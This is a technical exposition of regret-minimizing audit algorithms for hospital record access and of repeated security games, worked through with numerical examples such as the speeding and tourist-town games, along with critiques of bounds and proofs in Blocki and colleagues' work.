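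In each cycle, employees make accesses of each type, some of which are violations. The hospital chooses how many accesses of each type to inspect, within a budget. In the paper's example, there are 250 accesses to celebrity records, which cost 4 each to inspect, and 500 to other records, which cost 5 each. The budget of 1,500 can cover 125 inspections of the first type (500) and 200 of the second (1,000). Inspectors recognise every violation they inspect. Outsiders expose each remaining violation with a fixed probability p.

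For a single type, the loss in a cycle is

R_int · O_int + R_ext · O_ext + C · s,

where O_int is the number of violations that the inspectors find, O_ext is the number that outsiders expose, s is the number of inspections and C is the cost of each. R_int and R_ext are the damage to the hospital's reputation from one violation of each kind. (Blocki and colleagues subtract this sum from the hospital's maximum reputation, which makes no difference to regret.)

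This formula has no state, although reputation depends on the past. Blocki and colleagues remove the dependence by recording the full cost of a violation in the cycle in which it comes to light. Suppose a violation costs the hospital $800 in that cycle and $200 in the next, after which the public forgets it. The hospital records all $1,000 in the first cycle. Over many cycles, its average loss is almost the same as if it had recorded each amount when it was incurred. This works because each violation adds a fixed amount to the total. It would fail if a second scandal in a row did more damage than the first, because the cost of a violation would then depend on earlier violations.

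RMA calls each possible inspection plan an expert. In every cycle it does the following.

1. Set aside the plans that exceed the budget or the number of accesses in this cycle.
2. Choose one of the other plans at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Carry out the inspections, and use the results to estimate the loss that each available plan would have produced.
4. Multiply the weight of each available plan by γ raised to the power (its estimated loss − γ · the algorithm's expected estimated loss), where γ is slightly less than 1.

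The algorithm raises the weight of plans that did better than average and lowers the weight of the others. It is a variant of weighted majority that uses estimated losses instead of true ones. Some plans are unavailable in some cycles, so the regret against a plan counts only the cycles in which the hospital could have used it.

### How the estimator works

The method depends on step 3. A slide in *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes an auditor who has $3,000 per cycle and spends $100 per inspection, and so can inspect 30 of 100 accesses. If the auditor selects the 30 at random and finds three violations, the estimated total is 3 × 100/30 = 10.

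Suppose also that R_int is $1,000, R_ext is $20,000 and p is 0.3. If the inspectors miss a violation, it costs 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 on average. The hospital can now estimate the loss for every plan, including those it did not use.

| Inspections | Violations found | Violations missed | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | $60,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | $56,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | $52,000 |
| 30 | 3 | 7 | $48,000 |

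Each violation found saves $5,000, so inspections pay for themselves when there are more than two violations per 100 accesses. The estimate from a single cycle is rough. If there are 10 violations, its standard deviation is 4.6, and in about one cycle in 44 no violations are found and the estimate is zero.

Most auditors would rather not select accesses at random, because software can pick out the suspicious ones. Blocki and colleagues allow for this with a parameter β between 0 and 1. Each further inspection is β times as likely to find a violation as the one before. If there were a accesses and the auditor inspected s of them, the estimated number of violations is

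O_int · (1 − β^a)/(1 − β^s).

With β = 0.98, 30 inspections out of 100 find about 52% of the violations, so three finds imply a total of 5.7.

RMA's guarantee holds for any estimator with two properties.

- Accuracy: for every plan, the expected error of the estimated loss is zero in each cycle.
- Independence: the errors in different cycles are independent of each other.

The proof first uses standard results for weighted majority to show that regret is low when measured with the estimated losses. It then bounds the effect of the errors in those estimates. Because the errors are independent and average zero, their sum over T cycles is of order √T, which adds little to the regret per cycle.

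### How good the bound is

For losses between 0 and 1, Blocki and colleagues give an approximate bound on average regret of 2√(2 ln N/T), where N is the number of plans. For N = 100 and T = 1,000, this is 0.19. The table below compares this bound with two bounds on expected regret from Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2019 paper.

| Method | Bound per round | N = 100, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | √(2 ln N/T) | 0.10 |
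| RMA, approximate | 2√(2 ln N/T) | 0.19 |
| Bandit feedback | √(2N ln N/T) | 0.96 |

The bandit bound is five times as high as RMA's and would take 25,000 rounds to fall to 0.19. Bandit algorithms treat the 100 plans as unrelated, so they must try each one many times. RMA has to learn only how many violations there are, which any plan with at least one inspection helps to reveal. The number of plans therefore affects RMA's bound only through its logarithm.

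The approximate figure leaves out a large term. The full theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − ε, average regret is below

2√(2 ln N/T) + 2√(2 ln(4N/ε)/T) + (2 ln N)/T.

With ε = 0.01, N = 100 and T = 1,000, this sum is 0.49. In the paper's example, a hospital chooses among nine plans every day for five years. The bound is then 0.29, of which the first term contributes 0.10. The second term accounts for the risk that the estimation errors do not cancel out in a single run. If the violations do not depend on the hospital's random draws, the errors cancel on average over many runs, so the first term is the right one to compare with the bandit bound.

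The bound for Exp3 was already of order √(N ln N/T), which shrinks as fast as RMA's bound as T grows. RMA's advantage over Exp3 is in how its bound depends on the number of plans. Blocki and colleagues present their result as an improvement on a different earlier bound, of order N^(1/3) · ln N/T^(1/3), which they attribute to Auer and colleagues.

The bound in dollars also depends on what a loss of 1 stands for. The scale has to cover the highest estimate, which occurs when every inspected access is a violation and the hospital concludes that all 100 are. In the dollar example, the difference between no inspections and 30 would then be $147,000. For the four plans in that example and 1,000 cycles, the first term of the bound is 0.105, or about $15,500 per cycle. With 10 violations per cycle, the best and worst plans differ by only $12,000, so the theorem does not yet guarantee that RMA does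 better than the worst plan. Blocki and colleagues point out that this is a worst-case bound and that regret may be much lower when employees are not acting as adversaries.

### What the hospital has to know in advance

For the estimates to be accurate, the hospital must already know

- the probability p that outsiders expose a violation it missed,
- the value of β, which describes how good its selection software is,
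- the damage from each kind of violation,
- that its inspectors recognise every violation they look at.

Blocki and colleagues show that if the expected error in any of these can be as large as δ, the bound on average regret rises by δ, however many cycles there are.

Suppose the hospital in the dollar example assumes that p is 0.3 when it is really 0.05. A missed violation then costs $1,000 on average, the same as one that the inspectors find, so inspections save nothing. If there are 10 violations per cycle, the true loss is $13,000 with 30 inspections and $10,000 with none. RMA would still learn to carry out 30 inspections because the wrong value of p enters its estimates in every cycle, and its regret would stay near $3,000 per cycle.

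The hospital can easily misjudge β, because employees can learn which accesses the software flags. If the hospital selects accesses at random, it knows exactly what share of the violations it should find, but it gives up the advantage of its software. It could also select only some of the accesses at random and use those inspections to measure how well the software works.

Random inspections also help the hospital estimate p. A hospital that only waits for exposures cannot tell the rate of violations and the rate of exposure apart. One that inspects 30 of 100 accesses at random and finds three violations per cycle can estimate that it misses about seven. If outsiders expose 2.1 of these per cycle on average, p is about 0.3. This works only if exposures come soon after the violation. If many come years later, the hospital will underestimate p for a long time.

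The estimator also fails when the hospital inspects nothing, because s = 0 makes the formula 0/0. Blocki and colleagues suggest removing the option of inspecting nothing when the law requires a minimum level of auditing. Removing it also ensures that every cycle produces an estimate.

### What defenders see in other repeated security games

Research on repeated security games usually assumes that the defender sees more than a hospital does. In *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), Balcan, Blum and colleagues study a defender who faces one attacker per round and knows the payoffs of every attacker type, but not which type it is facing. If the defender learns the attacker's type after each round (full information), their algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order √T. If the defender sees only which target the attacker chose (partial information), the regret is of order T^(2/3).

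These are the rates of easy and hard games, but here the slower rate came from the algorithm rather than the game. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the algorithm setting aside rounds for exploration in every block of rounds. Their √T algorithm avoids this by learning from every round, but it needs to know the number of attacks on each target, including targets the defender left unprotected. A hospital with that information would already know how many celebrity records its staff had opened improperly, so it would have little need to audit.

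Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings assume much less in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (2016). Their defender knows neither its payoffs nor how attackers behave, and learns from what happens at the targets it protects. This can be enough because regret depends only on differences. Suppose an attack on an unprotected target causes some loss and an attack on a protected one causes none. For a given set of attacks, the defender's loss is then

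(loss with no protection at all) − (loss that protection prevented).

The first part is the same whichever targets the defender protects, so it cancels out of the regret. The defender sees the second part because it consists of attacks on protected targets. The defender can therefore bring its regret towards zero without learning its total loss.

This suits a hospital that seals records and logs attempts to open them, but not one that relies on audits, which discover a violation after the harm is done. If the hospital counts harm when it occurs, an inspection prevents none of that round's loss. It can help only by deterring later violations, and external regret does not account for that deterrence.

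*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* includes deterrence. An agency pays benefits according to what applicants claim, and it announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim before they decide whether to lie. In one example, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and the other half to 2, and the penalty for a false claim of 2 is 4. If the agency audits claims of 2 with probability p, a liar expects 2 − 4p, while an honest applicant with the lower entitlement gets 1. Applicants with the lower entitlement therefore gain by lying if p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 they are indifferent, and the model assumes that they do whatever is worst for the agency, so they all lie. The agency's payoff per applicant is 0.25 at 1/4 and almost 1.875 just above it. There is no best audit probability, because the agency can improve on any value above 1/4 by moving closer to 1/4.

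The agency sees every claim but learns the truth only about those it audits, and its payoff also depends on the false claims it paid without an audit. It can estimate these by importance weighting, because every policy on its list audits each claim worth faking with positive probability. The estimates are noisy when that probability is very low. If the agency knew that half of the applicants were entitled to the lower benefit, and everybody claimed the higher one, it could detect the fraud from the claims alone. In the learning version, however, the agency does not know this share, which can change from round to round.

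## What the defender's results should be compared with when play has memory

External regret does not account for deterrence, and the traffic example from Blocki and colleagues shows how badly this can mislead a defender. Their example involves a police chief and drivers, but it applies equally to a hospital and its staff.

### The speeding game

| Inspection | Chief, if drivers speed | Chief, if they don't | Driver who speeds | Driver who doesn't |
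|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.19 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Low inspection is the chief's dominant strategy, meaning it earns the chief more whatever the drivers do. But drivers who expect low inspection will speed, and the chief then earns only 0.2 per day.

Suppose the chief instead chooses high inspection on a random 20% of days, and drivers know this. A driver who speeds expects 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as one who doesn't. If drivers then keep to the limit, the chief earns

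0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94.

This figure assumes that indifferent drivers choose the action that is best for the chief. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as the usual one. If indifferent drivers all sped instead, the chief would earn 0.198. The chief can avoid this risk by choosing high inspection on 21% of days. Speeding is then strictly worse for drivers, and the chief still earns 0.937.

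External regret ranks these two chiefs in the wrong order. The one who always chooses low inspection and earns 0.2 has no regret, because high inspection would have earned 0.19 against the same speeding drivers. The one who earns 0.94 has a regret of 0.06, because low inspection every day would have earned 1 against drivers who never speed. But those drivers kept to the limit only because inspection was high on some days. Each day of high inspection adds at least 0.01 to total external regret, so an algorithm that minimises it, such as RMA, must almost entirely stop choosing high inspection.

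Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the defender plays different actions but the attacker still reacts to the original ones. They also show how an algorithm could exploit this. Suppose that whenever the defender plays one particular action, the attacker makes every action lose 1 in the next round. An algorithm that keeps playing this action loses 1 in almost every round, but its regret stays close to zero because every alternative does about as badly against the recorded losses.

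Minimising external regret can also prevent cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each per round, but their external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

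### Attackers who start afresh

Blocki and colleagues propose a form of regret in which the attacker does react to the compared strategy, but only for a limited time. They first define a k-adaptive attacker, who divides the game into windows of k + 1 rounds and forgets all earlier outcomes at the start of each window. After t rounds, this attacker's next action is

f(the last i outcomes, t), where i is the remainder when t is divided by k + 1.

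With k = 2, the attacker uses no outcomes in round 4, one in round 5, two in round 6 and none in round 7. The rule f also depends on t, so the attacker can behave differently in each window.

The value of k covers two extreme cases.

- With k = 0, the attacker never uses any outcomes and is therefore oblivious.
- With unlimited k, the attacker uses the whole history and is fully adaptive.

The real attacker, A, need not be k-adaptive. Suppose the real game produced the outcomes H. To evaluate another strategy, Blocki and colleagues construct a hypothetical attacker A_k. If the other strategy has produced the outcomes H′ over t rounds, then

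A_k(H′) = A(the first t − i outcomes of H, followed by the last i outcomes of H′).

In other words, A_k does what the real attacker would have done if the other strategy had taken over at the start of the current window. The k-adaptive regret of a defender D is then

R_k = max over f in S of P̄(f, A_k) − P̄(D, A_k),

where P̄ is the average payoff over T rounds and S is a set of experts that includes all fixed strategies. In a repeated game without states, k = 0 gives external regret. In a game with states, k = 0 still keeps the attacker's actions as they were, but the states change with the compared strategy.

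This definition suits a hospital with temporary staff, such as residents and contractors, who arrive without having seen earlier audits, adapt to what they see for a few cycles, and leave. The fit is imperfect because the windows all have the same length and each begins when the last one ends. Real contracts overlap, and new staff can ask their colleagues how strict the audits are.

If the attacker is k-adaptive, R_k is the same as regret with unlimited k. But with permanent staff, the flaw in external regret partly returns. Suppose an employee stops snooping for good after one heavy audit in the first cycle. In every later window, the hypothetical attacker remembers that audit, even if the comparison strategy never audits heavily. A strategy of never auditing heavily then appears to earn an almost perfect payoff, although it would not have deterred this employee. A larger k reduces the problem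 but makes regret harder to minimise.

### Tourists who stay for a week

Blocki and colleagues apply k-adaptive regret to a town where each driver is a tourist who stays for seven days. (They call this k = 7, but windows of k + 1 rounds would make it k = 6.) They consider two types of tourist, here called cautious and bold. On the first day, the cautious tourist keeps to the speed limit and the bold one speeds. From the second day on, both speed unless they have already seen high inspection.

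One fixed strategy is to choose high inspection on the first day of each week and low inspection on the other six. A chief can follow it by looking at the last six outcomes and choosing high inspection if all of them were low. Against either type of tourist, this earns 1 on each of the six low-inspection days. On the first day, it earns 0.7 against a cautious tourist and 0.19 against a bold one, so the daily averages are 6.7/7 = 0.96 and 6.19/7 = 0.88. The table compares this with other strategies.

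| High inspection | Average against cautious tourists | Average against bold tourists |
|---|---|---|
| First day of each visit | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Second day of each visit | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Every day | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| A random 20% of days | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Never | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The random strategy that earned 0.94 against informed drivers does much worse here, because these tourists don't know about it and speed until they see high inspection. The chance that they see none in the first six days is 0.8^6, or 26%.

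A chief who never chooses high inspection has no external regret in this town, but has a k-adaptive regret of 0.64 against cautious tourists and 0.68 against bold ones. These figures depend on all tourists arriving on the same day of the week. If high inspection falls on a bold tourist's fourth day, the average for that visit is only 0.54.

As with external regret, the chief does not need to know the drivers' payoffs but does need to see the chief's own payoffs, because the outcomes in this game show only the level of inspection (which drivers can judge by counting police cars). Suppose the drivers are residents who never speed. Never choosing high inspection is then the best strategy, and it earns the chief 1 instead of 0.96. The chief would observe the same outcomes as with bold tourists, so the chief can tell which strategy is better only from the payoffs.

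### A game that defeats every version of regret

Blocki and colleagues prove that, for every k, no algorithm can keep regret low in every stochastic game. Their proof uses a game with two states, one of which is a sink, meaning that the game can never leave it. The defender can play d1 or d2 and the attacker a1 or a2. The game moves to the sink only if they play d1 and a1 in the same round.

Suppose the defender receives 0 for d1 and 0.5 for d2 in the starting state, and 1 in every round spent in the sink. Consider the probability that the defender plays d1 in each round, given that the attacker has played only a2 so far.

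- If this probability is at least 1/2 in every round, the attacker never plays a1. Always playing d2 would have earned 0.5 per round, so the defender's regret is at least 0.25 per round.
- If the probability is below 1/2 in some round, the attacker plays a1 in that round and never again. Always playing d1 would have reached the sink and earned almost 1 per round in a long game. The defender misses the sink more than half the time and then earns at most 0.5 per round, so expected regret approaches a value above 0.25.

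Seeing the attacker's actions would not help the defender, because both players move at the same time. The attacker is oblivious in both cases, so regret is the same for every k. A bounded-memory game cannot contain a sink, a state that play can never leave, because its state holds only recent outcomes.

An attacker can create a similar trap even in a bounded-memory game if it remembers enough. Blocki and colleagues explain why a sliding window, in which the attacker always remembers the last k outcomes and nothing older, does not prevent this. An employee who remembers three cycles could mark a heavy audit in the first cycle by doing something visible, then repeat the action every third cycle to keep a reminder in memory. The employee's behaviour could then depend for ever on what the hospital did in the first cycle. Liu and colleagues show that a memory of a single round can be enough to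 make low regret impossible.

A k-adaptive attacker cannot use this trick, because it forgets everything, including its reminders, at the start of each window. The trick also fails in the speeding game, where the outcomes show only what the chief did. For their own algorithms, Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of earlier rounds on a player's behaviour fades exponentially, which also makes reminders ineffective.

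### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues define policy regret by letting the attacker react to the alternative from the first round. If the alternatives are single actions, it is

expected value of Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y),

where x_1, …, x_t are the defender's actions and f_t gives the loss in round t as a function of all of them so far. The k-adaptive regret with unlimited k applies the same idea to games with states and to a larger set of alternatives.

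Policy regret compares how a hospital did with how it would have done under another policy, which is what it would naturally want to know. But no algorithm can keep policy regret low if the attacker has unlimited memory. With N actions, the defender must play some action y in round 1 with probability at least 1/N. The attacker can make the defender lose 1 in every later round if its first action was y, and nothing otherwise. The defender's expected loss is then at least (T − 1)/N, but it would have lost nothing by always playing any other action. External regret is zero in this example, because the defender's action in a round doesn't affect its loss in that round.

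If the losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it, Arora and colleagues can adapt any bandit algorithm with low external regret.

1. Divide the game into blocks of W rounds, with W greater than m.
2. Let the algorithm choose an action at the start of each block, and play it for the whole block.
3. Give the algorithm the block's average loss, as if the block had been a single round.

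After the first m rounds of a block, the attacker remembers only the current action, so the defender sees what it would lose by always playing that action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, policy regret is at most

W · R(T/W) + Tm/W + W.

The term Tm/W comes from the first m rounds of each block. For an algorithm such as Exp3, whose regret is of order √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With 1,000 rounds, the blocks would be about ten rounds long, ignoring constants. According to *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024), Dekel and colleagues proved a lower bound of order T^(2/3) in 2014.

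The attacker's memory in this result covers only the defender's actions, so the attacker can't use its own past actions to keep track of earlier play. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive for repeated games, where an early change by one player can alter what the other sees and does long after m rounds have passed. They also criticise *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) for comparing the player only with constant actions and for assuming that opponents hardly react to recent play.

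The choice of alternatives also matters in the speeding game. High inspection every day is the best constant action against both types of tourist, and earns 0.70 or 0.63 depending on the type. A chief who earned the same would have no policy regret against single actions, but would still earn about 0.26 less per day than with the weekly strategy.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend policy regret to stochastic games with T episodes of H steps each. An alternative is now a policy, which assigns one of A actions to each of S states at every step. The attacker chooses its response to a policy before each episode. The table gives their results without logarithmic factors. The last row also leaves out the dependence on the size of the game.

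| Attacker | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | Linear in T |
| Limited memory | At least order √(T · (SA)^H) |
| Limited memory, same response rule throughout | At least order min(T, A^(HS)) |
| The same, and consistent | At most order √T |

With two actions, eight states and three steps, the defender has 2^24 policies, or about 16.8 million. Unless the attacker is consistent, two almost identical policies may lead to completely different responses, so the defender may have to try every policy. Regret can therefore grow in proportion to T for millions of episodes.

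A consistent attacker's behaviour in each state and step depends only on what the defender's policies prescribe there. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has reason to behave this way. The assumption is doubtful for hospital staff, because an employee considering opening a record in a quiet month may be deterred by how heavily the hospital would inspect after a complaint, which is part of the policy for a different state.

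The defender in their model sees both the state and the attacker's actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves regret of order √T when both are hidden. This result requires the attacker's response to change smoothly with the defender's policy, and the defender's observations to reveal, within a fixed number of steps, any relevant difference between the possible models of the game. It also assumes that the defender's payoff depends only on what it observes, so it does not cover a hospital whose losses include thefts it never hears about.

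### The Stackelberg benchmark

The Stackelberg benchmark is the payoff from the best strategy the defender could commit to if the attacker knew the strategy and responded in its best interest. In the speeding game, it is 0.94 per day. If the attacker's type varies at random from round to round, as in the model of Bollini and colleagues, the benchmark is an average over the types. Stackelberg regret is T times this payoff, minus the defender's total earnings. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that Stackelberg regret is policy regret in the special case where the attacker always plays its best response to the defender's current policy.

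*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes this benchmark as appropriate for security games in which attackers maximise their immediate payoff. The benchmark fully accounts for deterrence, and a defender can make this assumption about attackers more realistic by announcing its strategy. In an earlier paper on audits, Blocki and colleagues suggested that an organisation could publish its levels of inspection and punishment before each round.

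The benchmark is less suitable if attackers are badly informed. In the town with bold tourists, no strategy can earn more than 0.88, so every chief has a Stackelberg regret of at least 0.06 per day. The next table compares two chiefs in this town under all four definitions.

| Regret per day | Never high inspection | High inspection on the first day of each visit |
|---|---|---|
| External | 0 | 0.001 |
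| Policy, against single actions | 0.43 | −0.26 |
| k-adaptive | 0.68 | 0 |
| Stackelberg | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The first chief earns 0.20 per day and the second earns 0.88. The first does better only when they are compared by external regret. The first chief's Nash-value regret is also zero, because 0.20 is the most that a chief can guarantee against every possible driver.

According to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), the methods that efficiently learn the best commitment when the attacker's payoffs are unknown assume that the attacker considers only the current round. A permanent employee might instead think ahead and respond untruthfully for a while to mislead the hospital, as in the attacks that Gan and colleagues describe. Attackers may also be learning. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers opponents who minimise their own regret and finds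 that, without further assumptions, a player cannot learn to steer them towards the Stackelberg outcome.

The defender may also be unable to match the benchmark because it sees too little. Bollini and colleagues study a defender who initially knows nothing about the payoffs of the possible attacker types. If it sees the attacker's action but not its type, regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the attacker's payoffs. For 32-bit numbers, regret can be of order 2^64. The proof uses games in which only a tiny range of commitments leads to a response that benefits the defender. All commitments outside this range produce the same feedback, so the defender can find it only by trial and error. If the defender also learns the attacker's type after each round, regret falls to order √T for a fixed game. A hospital that doesn't see the attacker's actions has less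 information than either of these defenders.

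## Learning algorithms for games that remember only recent outcomes

In a bounded-memory game, the state is the list of the last m outcomes, so a mistake disappears from the state after m rounds. Blocki and colleagues use this property to turn such a game into an ordinary repeated game, in which the defender can run Exp3 or weighted majority. Of their three algorithms, BW works when the defender can list its candidate strategies, called experts. EXBW handles lists too long to write down, but the defender has to see the attacker's actions. EXBWII adapts EXBW to hidden actions.

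### Treating a block of rounds as one round

The defender divides the game into blocks of W rounds and treats each block as a single round of a game without states. Its choice for each block is a block strategy, which is a rule for picking each action based on the outcomes so far in the block. For example, the defender might inspect lightly until it detects a violation, then heavily for the rest of the block. The attacker also follows a block strategy.

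The new game is not quite stateless, because a block's payoff depends on its starting state. But if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the starting state can change a block's total payoff by at most m. We can see why by comparing two copies of a block that start in different states but have the same block strategies and random draws.

1. In the first round, neither player has seen an outcome from this block, so their actions are the same in both copies.
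2. The outcome depends only on the actions and the random draw, so it is also the same in both copies.
3. The players therefore choose the same actions in the second round, and so on until the end of the block.
4. Only the payoffs can differ, because they depend on the state. After m rounds, the state contains only outcomes from the current block, so from then on the states and payoffs are equal.

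The table shows this for m = 3. Outcomes are listed newest first, and 1 marks a cycle in which a violation was discovered.

| Round of the block | State in the first copy | State in the second copy | Outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The starting state therefore makes a difference of at most m/W per round, which is 0.25 for blocks of 12 rounds and 0.1 for blocks of 30. Longer blocks reduce this bound but leave the defender with fewer blocks to learn from. The argument fails at step 2 if outcomes depend on earlier rounds, as late complaints do.

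### BW: Exp3 on blocks

BW uses Exp3 to choose an expert at the start of each block, follows that expert for W rounds, and then gives Exp3 a payoff for the block. Blocki and colleagues use the payoff that the expert would have earned from a standard starting state. A defender who does not see the attacker's actions cannot calculate that payoff for the first m rounds of each block, but can use the payoff actually received instead. The starting state still adds at most m/W to average regret.

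With N experts and blocks of W = T^(1/4) rounds, Blocki and colleagues bound average k-adaptive regret by

(m + 4√(N ln N))/T^(1/4).

(In k-adaptive regret, a hypothetical attacker reacts to the compared strategy within windows of k + 1 rounds. W must be a multiple of the window length, so that the attacker forgets earlier outcomes just as a new block starts.)

The bound approaches zero, but very slowly. With m = 3 and two actions, there are 256 fixed strategies. The numerator is 3 + 4 × 37.7 = 153.7, so the bound falls below 0.1 only when T^(1/4) exceeds 1,537. That takes about 5.6 × 10^12 rounds, or about 15 billion years at one audit per day.

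Much of this comes from loose accounting. Exp3 plays T/W rounds, each worth up to W, so its own bound gives an average regret of at most

m/W + 2.63√(W N ln N/T).

As with the blocks of Arora and colleagues, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives total regret of order T^(2/3). The block length in BW gives a larger regret, of order T^(3/4). In the example, blocks of 90 rounds reduce the bound to 0.1 after about 200 million rounds. This is 28,000 times faster, but would still take more than 500,000 years of daily audits.

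The rest of the delay comes from the number of experts, because Exp3 has to try each one separately. A hospital that shortlists four strategies would need about 780,000 rounds.

### EXBW: weights on traces

With m = 10, there are 2^1024 fixed strategies, too many for any computer to store a weight for each. EXBW instead stores weights for the pieces from which strategies are built. It requires that the defender see the attacker's actions after each block and that the attacker be oblivious.

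A trace is a possible beginning of a block: a starting state, followed by alternating defender actions and outcomes, and ending with a defender action. For example, "start in (0, 0, 0), inspect lightly, see a violation, inspect heavily" is a trace. A block strategy is consistent with this trace if it would choose those actions after those outcomes. After each block, EXBW calculates a loss for every trace that begins in the right state:

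(loss from the last action in the state reached) × (probability of the trace's outcomes, given both players' actions).

A block strategy's expected loss in the block is the sum of these losses over all traces consistent with the strategy. Weighted majority would multiply the strategy's weight by β raised to the power of this sum, where β is slightly less than 1. EXBW instead multiplies each trace's weight by β raised to the power of that trace's loss. Because β^(x + y) = β^x · β^y, the product of a strategy's trace weights equals the weight that weighted majority would have given it.

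The defender must also draw a strategy with probability proportional to its weight without listing every strategy. It does this by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the block. The table gives an example for a block of two rounds and a single starting state.

| First action | Its weight | Second action after a quiet round | Second action after a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
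| Heavy | 0.9 | heavy 0.5, light 1.0 | heavy 0.8, light 0.2 | 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.35 |
| Light | 0.8 | heavy 0.6, light 0.9 | heavy 0.7, light 0.5 | 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.44 |

The weights of the eight block strategies add up to 1.35 + 1.44 = 2.79. The defender starts with a heavy inspection with probability 1.35/2.79 = 0.484. If a quiet round follows, it chooses a light inspection with probability 1.0/1.5 = 0.667. If a violation is detected, it chooses a heavy inspection with probability 0.8. The strategy that makes these three choices thus has probability 0.484 × 0.667 × 0.8 = 0.258. This equals its share of the total weight, since its weight is 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.72/2.79 = 0.258.

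Blocki and colleagues' formula for this step adds the totals for different outcomes, but it should multiply them. A strategy needs an action for every possible outcome, so the number of combinations is a product. In the example, adding would give 2.25 for heavy and 2.16 for light, which would favour the wrong first action. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the correct rule in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*. They show that a player can run weighted majority over all the strategies of a game with a tree of possible moves, in time proportional to the size of the tree. Researchers had thought this impractical because the number of strategies is exponential.

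### How much EXBW saves, and what it guarantees

EXBW uses blocks of W = m/γ rounds, where γ is the average regret the defender will tolerate. For m = 3 and γ = 0.25, a block has 12 rounds. With two actions and two outcomes, a block strategy specifies an action for each of 4,095 possible situations. An expert in EXBW consists of one block strategy for each of the eight starting states. There are 2^32,760 experts, a number with 9,862 digits, but only about 89 million traces.

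If the game has n states, EXBW's running time is T · n^(O(1/γ)). This is polynomial in n for any fixed γ, but the exponent grows quickly as γ falls. With γ = 0.1, the same game has 6 × 10^18 traces. With m = 10 and γ = 0.25, it has about 8 × 10^26 traces, so EXBW is also infeasible in the case where the fixed strategies can't be listed.

Let N now stand for the number of block strategies for one starting state. The logarithm of the number of experts is then n ln N, and the standard bound for weighted majority gives an average regret of

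γ + O(√(W n ln N/T)).

The γ comes from the starting states, since m/W = γ. Blocki and colleagues give a second term that is W times as large because it measures regret per block, not per round. In the example with m = 3 and γ = 0.25, ignoring constant factors, the second term falls to 0.1 after 27 million rounds. If the defender lists the 256 fixed strategies and runs weighted majority on blocks of 12 rounds, reaching 0.1 takes about 6,700 rounds. EXBW reduces the computing time for long lists of experts, but learning from a longer list still takes more rounds.

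### Strategies that carry information between blocks

Blocki and colleagues state their bounds for all fixed strategies, but their proof has a gap. They argue that the starting state makes a difference of at most m, which holds only for block strategies, because those don't depend on anything before the block. A fixed strategy depends on the state, so earlier outcomes can affect its play indefinitely. In the tourist town, for example, the chief's best strategy is to inspect heavily whenever the last six outcomes were low. If the first heavy inspection falls on the tourists' fourth day, every later one will too.

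An example with m = 1 shows how much can go wrong. A thief targets one of two wards. In each round the hospital audits one ward or splits its auditors between both. Splitting always earns 0.6, while auditing a single ward earns 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise. The outcome is the name of the audited ward, or "split".

In the last round of each block, a new thief arrives whose target was decided in advance by a coin toss. If the hospital audits a single ward, it earns nothing but learns the new target from the outcome. If it splits its auditors, it earns 0.6 and learns nothing.

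One fixed strategy is to audit the ward given in the last outcome. After the first block, the defender always knows the target, so the strategy scores 1 in every round except the last of each block. With blocks of ten rounds, its average score is 0.9.

EXBW credits a strategy only with what it earns within a block. In the last round of a block, splitting earns 0.6 more than auditing one ward, so EXBW learns to split in that round. As a result, it starts almost every block without knowing the target and averages at most about 0.6. Its regret stays near 0.3, although γ is only 0.1.

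The bounds do hold for block strategies, which include versions of the fixed strategies that restart in every block from an assumed state. These are enough in the tourist town because, if the blocks consist of whole weeks and the chief assumes at the start of each block that the last six outcomes were low, heavy inspections fall on the first day of each visit.

A defender who sees an oblivious attacker's actions could also close the gap for a short list of experts by simulating the state that each fixed strategy would have reached by now and starting the next block from there. This simulation is impossible when the attacker's actions are hidden.

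### EXBWII: learning when actions are hidden

The attacker's actions affect the loss of a trace through both the payoff and the probability of the outcomes. If the defender sees these actions, then after each block it can calculate a loss for every trace from the current starting state, about 11 million in the example. Otherwise, it learns only about the 12 traces along the path it followed.

EXBWII estimates the other losses by experiment.

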